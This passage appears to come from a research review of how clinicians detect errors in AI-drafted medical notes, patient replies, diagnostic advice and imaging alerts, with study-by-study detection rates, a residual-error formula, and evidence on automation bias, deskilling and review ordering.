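A passage could count under several subjects, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Changes to wording and tone were much less common. One clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg" twice a day. Others changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to".

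Some of these edits clearly corrected mistakes, while others made a correct statement more precise. The researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the draft or the clinician's version was right. All the notes in the sample contained edits, so the study does not show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes from the pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unedited. Half the notes had less than 9% of their words changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which probably reflects differences in style as well as in care.

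*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit these notes. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, fewer than mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs (25), meeting billing or legal requirements (25), or making the note more professional or quicker to read (26).

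The errors clinicians described often involved other people in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders from when a nurse came in about a different patient. Clinicians also said that drafts turned their tentative remarks into firm diagnoses. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. A neurosurgeon added details of earlier physical therapy because insurers require them before approving an operation.

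The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how many errors clinicians catch. A doctor may rewrite half a note to shorten it for colleagues, or prevent an overdose by changing a single word. The Davis figures also suggest that many edits serve purposes other than correcting errors. Physicians there reported no concerns in 68% of the notes they rated and left only 14.9% of notes unedited, although the two figures come from different sets of notes.

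Some clinicians make checking easier by changing how they talk during the visit. If a patient points to a rash, the doctor may say aloud that it is on the right arm so the AI scribe can record it. Others summarise the plan at the end. Guo and colleagues warn that speaking in medical terms for the scribe could confuse the patient.

UK general practitioners (GPs) report similar habits. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16% said they corrected 10% or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 20 of the 141 rated them significant to critical.

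The GPs most often reported errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex medical history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%). Doctors should check drafts from these visits with particular care. The GPs volunteered for the survey and could report only the errors they had noticed. Those who correct very little may have better drafts or may be reading them less closely.

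### Following one reply to the send button

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic through its online portal: "My ankle has been swollen since I started the new blood pressure tablets. Should I stop taking them? I'm flying to Spain on Friday." The doctor opens the message and finds an AI-drafted reply below it, which explains that swelling is a common side effect of amlodipine, tells the patient not to stop the tablets without medical advice, and suggests raising the legs.

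The doctor has to compare the draft with the patient's message and the chart. The chart confirms that the new tablets are amlodipine, as the draft says, and also shows a knee operation three weeks ago. The patient mentioned swelling in only one ankle, but amlodipine usually makes both swell. Swelling in one leg after surgery can be a sign of a blood clot, which could travel to the lungs.

Every sentence in the draft is accurate, but the reply as a whole could be dangerous. The doctor could send it, edit it, start again or pass the message to a colleague. In this case the doctor phones the patient, arranges a same-day scan and sends a short message confirming the appointment instead of the draft.

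The record would then contain the sent message, the doctor's name and the time, and perhaps a note of the phone call. If the doctor had sent the original draft without opening the chart, the record of the message could look much the same. To tell the two cases apart, the clinic would need to keep the draft and a log of what the doctor opened.

Many messages are simpler. A reply about when to fast before a blood test, for example, may need only a quick read. But the doctor has to read each message, and sometimes the chart, to know whether it is simple.

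### Three checks on a recommendation

Suppose the scan finds a clot in the patient's leg, and the doctor asks an AI system which blood thinner to prescribe. The screen shows a recommended drug and dose, a short explanation and citations to two clinical trials. The three steps Ashoo lists would go as follows.

1. **Does the source exist, and does it contain what the AI attributes to it?** The doctor follows the citation and finds the passage, which is easiest if the AI quotes it.
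2. **Has the AI interpreted the source correctly?** The trial may have found that the drug worked as well as an older one, while the AI describes it as better. It may have excluded people with kidney disease. To notice this, the doctor has to understand the trial's methods and limitations, as well as any studies that conflict with it.
3. **Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence, and does it fit this patient?** The patient has had recent surgery, which raises the risk of bleeding, and may take other medicines that interact with the drug.

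The first two checks start from a source that the AI has supplied, but the third has no passage to compare the conclusion with. No trial states the right treatment for this particular patient, so the doctor has to work out which facts matter, what the alternatives are and how to weigh the risks, just as they would have done without the AI. The citations may not help much, since the most important study could be one that the AI left out.

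An answer can therefore pass the first two checks and fail the third. Each trial may support the drug for the patients it studied, even though neither trial included anyone with this patient's combination of problems. Ashoo asks how much mental work the AI has saved if a physician must do this much checking to find the error.

The earlier checks matter too. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, in which the rate of evidence support was only 60% to 65%.

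Some recommendations take less work to check. An experienced doctor may immediately recognise a standard treatment for a common problem. A doctor who has already chosen a drug can use the AI as a second opinion, and needs to investigate only if the AI disagrees. This check is quick because the doctor has already done the reasoning. Ashoo accepts that AI can still be useful for finding information or suggesting a diagnosis the doctor had overlooked.

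After checking the recommendation, the doctor can follow it, adapt it, reject it or consult a specialist. The patient's record shows the prescription but not whether the doctor opened either trial. If the doctor used a separate program, the record may not include the recommendation.

### Looking for what is missing

Omissions are hard to catch in every kind of output, because the clinician must notice something that is not on the screen. A radiologist can check an orange alert by looking for a clot at the location it marks, but checking a grey indicator means searching hundreds of images, just as without the tool. The 97% agreement on scans without an alert does not show how many radiologists made that search.

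One staff member in the NHS study worried that people might be falsely reassured and dismiss an X-ray as normal because the AI had missed a subtle abnormality. Another had found several cancers that the AI had missed.

A radiologist who checks an AI-drafted report only by confirming each sentence will not find what the draft left out, and the report can read just as smoothly with a finding missing. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports.

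A scribe's note may leave out something the patient denied. Clinicians at Irvine often had to add these negative answers, such as no history of cancer. They matter because they show which diagnoses the doctor considered and why some became less likely. Clinicians rely on memory to notice that one is missing. At Davis, the median gap between a visit and the physician's quality review of the draft was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was more than 21 hours.

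A clinician can check what a draft contains by going through it line by line. Finding omissions involves much of the work that the draft was supposed to save, because the clinician has to go back to the scan, the conversation, the chart or the medical literature and decide what the draft should have included.

A fixed template can make some omissions visible. The template in the eye-tracking study had a line for each of several findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Where the AI found nothing, it had to enter "none" or "normal", and the reader could question that answer. But the template had no line for a broken rib, so it would not have prompted a reader who relied on it to look for one.

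## How many AI errors clinicians catch

A clinic usually cannot tell how many AI errors its clinicians catch, because it learns of an error only when someone notices it. Researchers measure the detection rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the checking clinician notices and corrects. They either plant errors in AI output and see which ones clinicians correct, or find errors in real AI drafts by comparing them with the patient's record and check whether those errors remain in the signed version.

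The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently. Detection rates in the studies below range from about one error in six to about five in six, and they seem to depend heavily on what the error looks like.

### Planted errors

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulated exercise, each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one of the four misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot,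 and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* found that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

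Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. At least 65% left each error in place, so at least 20% edited each draft but missed the error. A clinic that used edits to measure careful checking would have counted those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, vigilance could be lower still in practice, where serious errors may be rarer. In the California scribe pilot, physicians found a potentially serious error in about one draft note in 19, whereas four of the 18 drafts in this study contained one. But physicians may take more care over a message to a real patient than over an exercise. The study had no group that wrote replies without AI drafts, so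 it is unknown how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot on their own.

A study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026 found a lower detection rate. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This is worrying because a hospital might accept a low overall detection rate if it could assume that doctors check dangerous cases more carefully.

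Ashoo cautions against applying the figure to experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which suggests that experience helps doctors catch AI errors, but that experienced doctors still miss some. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

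| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The comparison combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones, so the harm may not account for the whole drop. Radiologists might also come to distrust a real tool that was wrong this often.

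### Flawed advice on a diagnosis

Doctors may be more willing to ignore an AI system's diagnosis after training in how such systems fail. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

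Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and conventional medical resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

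The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the other half of the cases were unaffected, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Ashoo's scores for this trial, 90% and 76%, differ because they measure only whether the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct.

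According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The other physicians in the flawed-advice group presumably never saw the errors, so the average may understate how much the errors affected those who did.

The trial shows that AI training did not prevent automation bias. Ashoo goes too far in concluding that the training made no difference, because all 44 physicians had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

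Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection in a reply, arguing that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague might make the same kind of error, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial cannot settle this, because both groups received advice from the same source and only its accuracy differed. A better test would add two groups who are told the advice came from a senior colleague, one given the same flawed text and the other given correct advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points under either label, the reply would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label but only five under the colleague's, the extra nine points would be evidence of automation bias.

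The trial also needed a group that received no advice. Its control group had error-free help from GPT-4o, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below a no-advice baseline. However, wrong advice from a human might have had the same effect.

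AI errors get through whether doctors give software special deference or can be misled by any plausible suggestion, but the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI, which the same group later tried in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, make most sense if doctors defer to software in particular. If any plausible suggestion can mislead them, it may help more to have them reach their own view before they see the AI's suggestion.

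### Errors in real drafts

Clinicians have caught more errors in some studies of real AI drafts. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home to receive either standard discharge documents or ones drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

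Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice if the AI output lists a treatment that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it appears where the reader expects a medical term and may look plausible. For example, "PE" can stand for "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism", and a doctor who skims the sentence may see the term they meant instead of the one the AI wrote.

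The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 58 final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring about the errors that clinicians missed, but with so few records, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool on 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul. They had built it on Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. Six emergency physicians each edited all 50 drafts. An audit found one fabrication in the drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

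The result shows that checking can work, but one error is not enough to estimate a general detection rate. The physicians also had the advantage of remembering the details, because they had written their own notes for the same 50 cases and taken only an hour's break before they saw the drafts.

The audit also found six drafts with omissions. Of 36 notes that physicians had written by hand, 21 left out the same items. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing details were probably not important for safety. Alternatively, physicians may be unlikely to notice that something is missing if they would not have thought to include it. The audit did not measure how often physicians restored the missing items, so it gives no detection rate for omissions.

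### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, reports a more impressive result, with human review reducing clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016.

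The doctors worked at two American health care organisations. Software converted each dictation into text, a transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

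| Version of the note | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's signature | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages refer to notes, not errors. The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then reduced the remainder by about half. A clinic that uses an AI scribe without a transcriptionist should not expect its doctors to match the combined result. But the doctors' own rate may understate what they could catch, since they saw only the errors that a professional editor had missed.

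The kinds of error have also changed. In 2016 the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", which any reader might question. A modern language model's errors are more likely to be fluent sentences that fit the rest of the note. Some of the older errors were subtle too. One doctor prescribed the opioid painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed, but the software left out "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so the signed note appeared to order regular doses.

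Clinicians seem to catch errors most easily when the errors contradict something they already know. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A hospital measuring its own detection rate should therefore do so separately for each kind of error, because an average over invented treatments and wrong abbreviations would hide which kind clinicians miss more often.

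### Errors that remain after the check

A clinician can also introduce errors. A wrongful override is a clinician's change of a correct AI output into an incorrect one, such as deleting a true statement from a note or dismissing a real blood clot. The residual error includes both the AI errors that the clinician misses and the errors that the clinician introduces:

**residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

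Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. The share of all outputs that are AI errors the clinician misses is *e*(1 − *d*), and the share that are correct but wrongly overridden is (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs and 30 of them (3%) are wrong. If the clinician detects 15.8% of the errors, as the junior clinicians did with GPT-4o, and corrects them, about 25 remain. If the clinician also wrongly overrides 1% of the 970 correct outputs, that adds about 10 errors. The total is about 35, compared with 30 if nobody had checked anything. The 3% and the 1% are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

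The check reduces the number of errors only if the residual error is lower than *e*:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting *e* from both sides and rearranging gives:

d > f(1 − e) / e

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.97 / 0.03, or about 0.32, so the check helps only if the clinician detects more than about 32% of the AI's errors. The next table applies other detection rates from the studies to the same imaginary tool. These results are also illustrative, because the studies involved different tasks and different kinds of error.

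| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | AI errors missed, out of 30 | Total errors, including about 10 introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | Junior clinicians checking GPT-4o | 25 | 35 |
| 27% | Wrong abbreviations in the children's emergency department | 22 | 32 |
| 33% | Primary care physicians checking draft replies | 20 | 30 |
| 49% | Doctors signing transcribed notes in 2016 | 15 | 25 |
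| 82% | Unsupported additions in the children's emergency department | 5 | 15 |

The primary care physicians would be almost exactly at the break-even point, so their check would take time and leave the number of errors practically unchanged.

The condition is equivalent to *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a tool with a 3% error rate, the clinician must be more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. Becoming warier of every output does not achieve this, because the clinician will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs, which are about 32 times as common.

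As the AI improves, it becomes harder for clinicians to correct more errors than they introduce. If the tool's error rate fell to 1% and clinicians still wrongly overrode 1% of correct outputs, they would have to catch more than 99% of the tool's errors to reduce the total. If its error rate were 0.5%, the total would rise even if they caught every error. But clinicians may interfere less with a tool they have learned to trust. If they wrongly overrode only 0.1% of correct outputs, they would need to catch only about 10% of the errors made by a tool with a 1% error rate.

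The formula counts all errors equally, which is rarely right in medicine. A check that catches a few dangerous errors and introduces many trivial ones could be well worth having. If the errors that clinicians introduce were, on average, half as harmful as the AI errors they might catch, the break-even detection rate in the main example would fall from 32% to 16%, and even the junior clinicians would come close to it.

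The result also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. O'Kane and colleagues cite studies that found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, while the California physicians found them in 11.5% of notes. Either figure could be used for *e*, but *d* and *f* would have to use the same unit. In a long note, the AI has many chances to make a mistake, and the clinician has just as many chances to make a correct sentence wrong.

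All of these calculations compare checked AI output with the same output unchecked, so they do not show whether a clinician would do better without the AI.

### When clinicians change correct output

Studies that plant errors in AI output usually report more on how clinicians handled the wrong outputs than the correct ones. As a result, there is much less evidence on clinicians wrongly overriding correct outputs than on missed errors. Much of the evidence on wrongful overrides comes from comparing clinicians using AI with the AI alone.

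*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, run in late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the cases.

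The trial did not show the physicians GPT-4's best answers, so its results do not establish that they rejected a lot of good advice. They had to decide what to ask it, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and entered the full text of each case. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used such a tool at most once before. Some physicians may never have seen the advice that would have raised their score. The trial shows that access to a strong model did not help these physicians much, but it provides little evidence of how often they would have overridden a correct answer if they had seen one.

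The eye-tracking study of chest X-rays is closer to a direct test, because its template already contained the AI's answers. On balance, the readers' changes moved the reports away from the experts' view, so the readers must have added more error by overriding correct answers than they removed by fixing wrong ones. The readers were trainees and students, and specialists might have done better.

Song and colleagues compared drafts with edited notes in a similar way. Three emergency physicians rated both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

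| Average rating | Handwritten note | AI draft | AI draft after a physician's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The physicians' edits made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and, according to the raters, slightly less correct. This is weak evidence of harm, because the raters often disagreed about correctness and saw each AI draft six times. When the researchers counted only the ratings from the first viewing, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. The edited notes also scored higher than the handwritten ones on all four measures, so doctors and patients could still benefit from the tool even if the edits added little.

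Newer trials are more favourable to physicians who use AI, although many do not isolate the effect of checking its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reviews some of them. A trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in how physicians handled patient care tasks. Other work suggests larger benefits when physicians have had AI training or when the AI is part of a collaborative process, such as the one Everett and colleagues tested. The 2026 study used a voice-based assistant that made suggestions during simulated consultations, and it found signs of overreliance.

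A JAMA essay, however, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together, Medical Economics reported in August 2026. One possible explanation, based on the formula, is that when the AI makes very few errors, even a low rate of wrongful overrides can add as many errors as the clinician catches.

This argument is strongest for written cases, in which the AI and the physician have the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may also know that the patient refuses blood transfusions or has stopped taking a medicine, so a change that looks wrong from the file may be right for that patient. To measure wrongful overrides properly, researchers would need to show clinicians outputs known to be correct for real patients and find out why the clinicians changed any of them.

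### Skill loss

Clinicians may also catch fewer errors over time if regular use of AI weakens their skills. A clinician who checks AI output needs enough skill to do the task without it, particularly to find what the AI has missed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

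The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Doctors therefore found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100, though the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

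That is a large drop in a short time, but the study was observational. The centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI only after the tool arrived, so the patients before and after may not have been comparable. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out that detection was falling anyway.

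The workload also changed. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so they may have been more tired or hurried. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had any AI. Loss of unaided skill would not easily explain a lower rate when the AI was there to help. A change in patients or workload could explain the falls both with and without AI.

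Even if AI did cause the drop in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when there is no box, and this habit of attention might disappear after a few weeks without the tool. To distinguish such a habit from a loss of skill, researchers could withdraw the AI for several months and see whether the doctors' detection rate recovered.

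Later evidence from radiology is just as hard to interpret. The radiologists in the 2026 study of lung scans rejected far fewer of the tool's alerts by the second year. But the study did not test how well they read scans without the tool, so it cannot show whether their own skill had changed. Hospitals could find out by having clinicians read a small random sample of cases without AI each month and tracking the results over several years.

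## Ways of arranging the review to catch more errors

How often clinicians catch AI errors depends partly on when they see the AI output and what appears beside it, and hospitals and software makers can change both. Researchers have tried having doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI output, showing them evidence that helps them check it, and warning them when it may be wrong. Some of these changes raised doctors' scores, but few of the trials measured whether doctors caught more errors.

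### Who judges first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may find it hard to set aside, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's answer, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. But seeing the AI's answer early may lead the doctor to consider a diagnosis they would not have thought of.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before they gave their own with showing it afterwards. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's analysis first. The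 other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored 254 completed cases.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

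The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points or more. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

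The 75% baseline is the first-attempt score of the physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's analysis, so their rise to 82% reflects both the AI's help and a second look at the case. After they saw the analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These results are weak evidence about error detection. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so a physician who copied it would have done better on average, and an arrangement that encouraged copying could look like the better one. Everett and colleagues also planted no errors in the AI's output. One physician noticed that the AI had called a temperature of 99.6°F a fever, but the scores do not show how many similar mistakes other physicians missed.

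Asking the AI second also caused a problem in the trial. Physicians who judged first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to disregard those answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. A physician may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has only repeated the physician's own idea.

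*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in 21 versions of eight models. In simulations using data from the earlier trial, showing the AI the clinician's reasoning raised the share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's from 8.3% to 79.4%. In tests on 61 published cases, models given reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

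Beginning the clinician's message with a statement of uncertainty, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", helped some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points after seeing the flawed reasoning, but recovered them with this change. Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the AI's own answer before entering the clinician's. Software could do this automatically by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the clinician had committed to an answer, so that neither influenced the other's first judgement.

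An image classifier does not have this problem, because its answer depends only on the image. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each, with help from such a classifier. Some gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's prediction. Others saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders.

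Showing physicians the AI's answer first may have made them defer to it more. Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. The share of deferential physicians rose most, by 19 percentage points, when a language model explained the prediction in words. But each of the study's eight conditions had about 19 physicians, so this difference amounts to roughly four people.

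The task was also so hard that, without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI would probably still have been wrong on the few cases it got wrong, and so could have been counted as deferring to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of the study, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That is plausible, but the study is too small and its measure of deference too crude to establish it.

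Doctors who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI detected something they had overlooked, and a similar number did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

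Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer at least gives the hospital a record of both answers. If a radiologist's first reading was right and the final report is wrong, the hospital can see that the AI's answer probably caused the change. It can't see this when the radiologist only edits an AI draft, because there is no record of a first reading.

The main drawback of having physicians judge first is that it can take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI output first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

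Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI output would defeat the purpose of AI-drafted text, since a doctor would have to write a note before seeing the scribe's version. It makes more sense for scans and diagnoses, where the first judgement can be a few words. It can also work with the draft British guidance that the AI analysis should be ready before the radiologist starts, as long as the software hides the result until the radiologist has recorded a view.

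### Evidence beside the output

Many imaging tools display a saliency map, a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the AI's prediction. The map shows the doctor where to look, but not whether the prediction is right. If a tool wrongly reports a collapsed lung, a bright patch over the top of the lung shows only which area influenced the prediction.

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of evidence. Their software retrieves four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of the diagnosis the AI predicted, and the doctor compares them with the patient's X-ray. If the AI predicts a collapsed lung, all four examples might show the thin edge of the lung pulled away from the chest wall. If the patient's X-ray has no such edge, the doctor has a reason to reject the prediction. The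 "two factors" are the software's retrieval of suitable examples and the doctor's recognition of the same disease in the patient's image.

Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three without AI help, three with the AI's prediction alone, three with the prediction and an optional saliency map, and three with the prediction and retrieved examples. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

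| What the physician saw | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and retrieved examples | 69% | 27% |

The retrieved examples seem to have helped a little when the AI was right, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. When the AI was wrong, physicians did no better with the examples than with the prediction alone, and only two percentage points better than with saliency maps. Accuracy with retrieval would be about 55% across all the images. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall figure, but that covers only the images the AI got right.

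Physicians who saw no AI prediction were right on only 24% of the images that the AI got wrong, so these images were hard for physicians too. Wrong predictions did not noticeably mislead the physicians, but their accuracy had little room to fall. Each physician saw, on average, only one such image in each format. The study is an early test and cannot rule out that retrieval helps physicians catch errors on easier images.

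The method itself may also make some errors more convincing. If the AI confuses two diseases that look alike, its examples of the wrong disease may resemble the patient's image. Also showing examples of the closest alternative diagnosis could help, because the doctor would then have to choose between the two.

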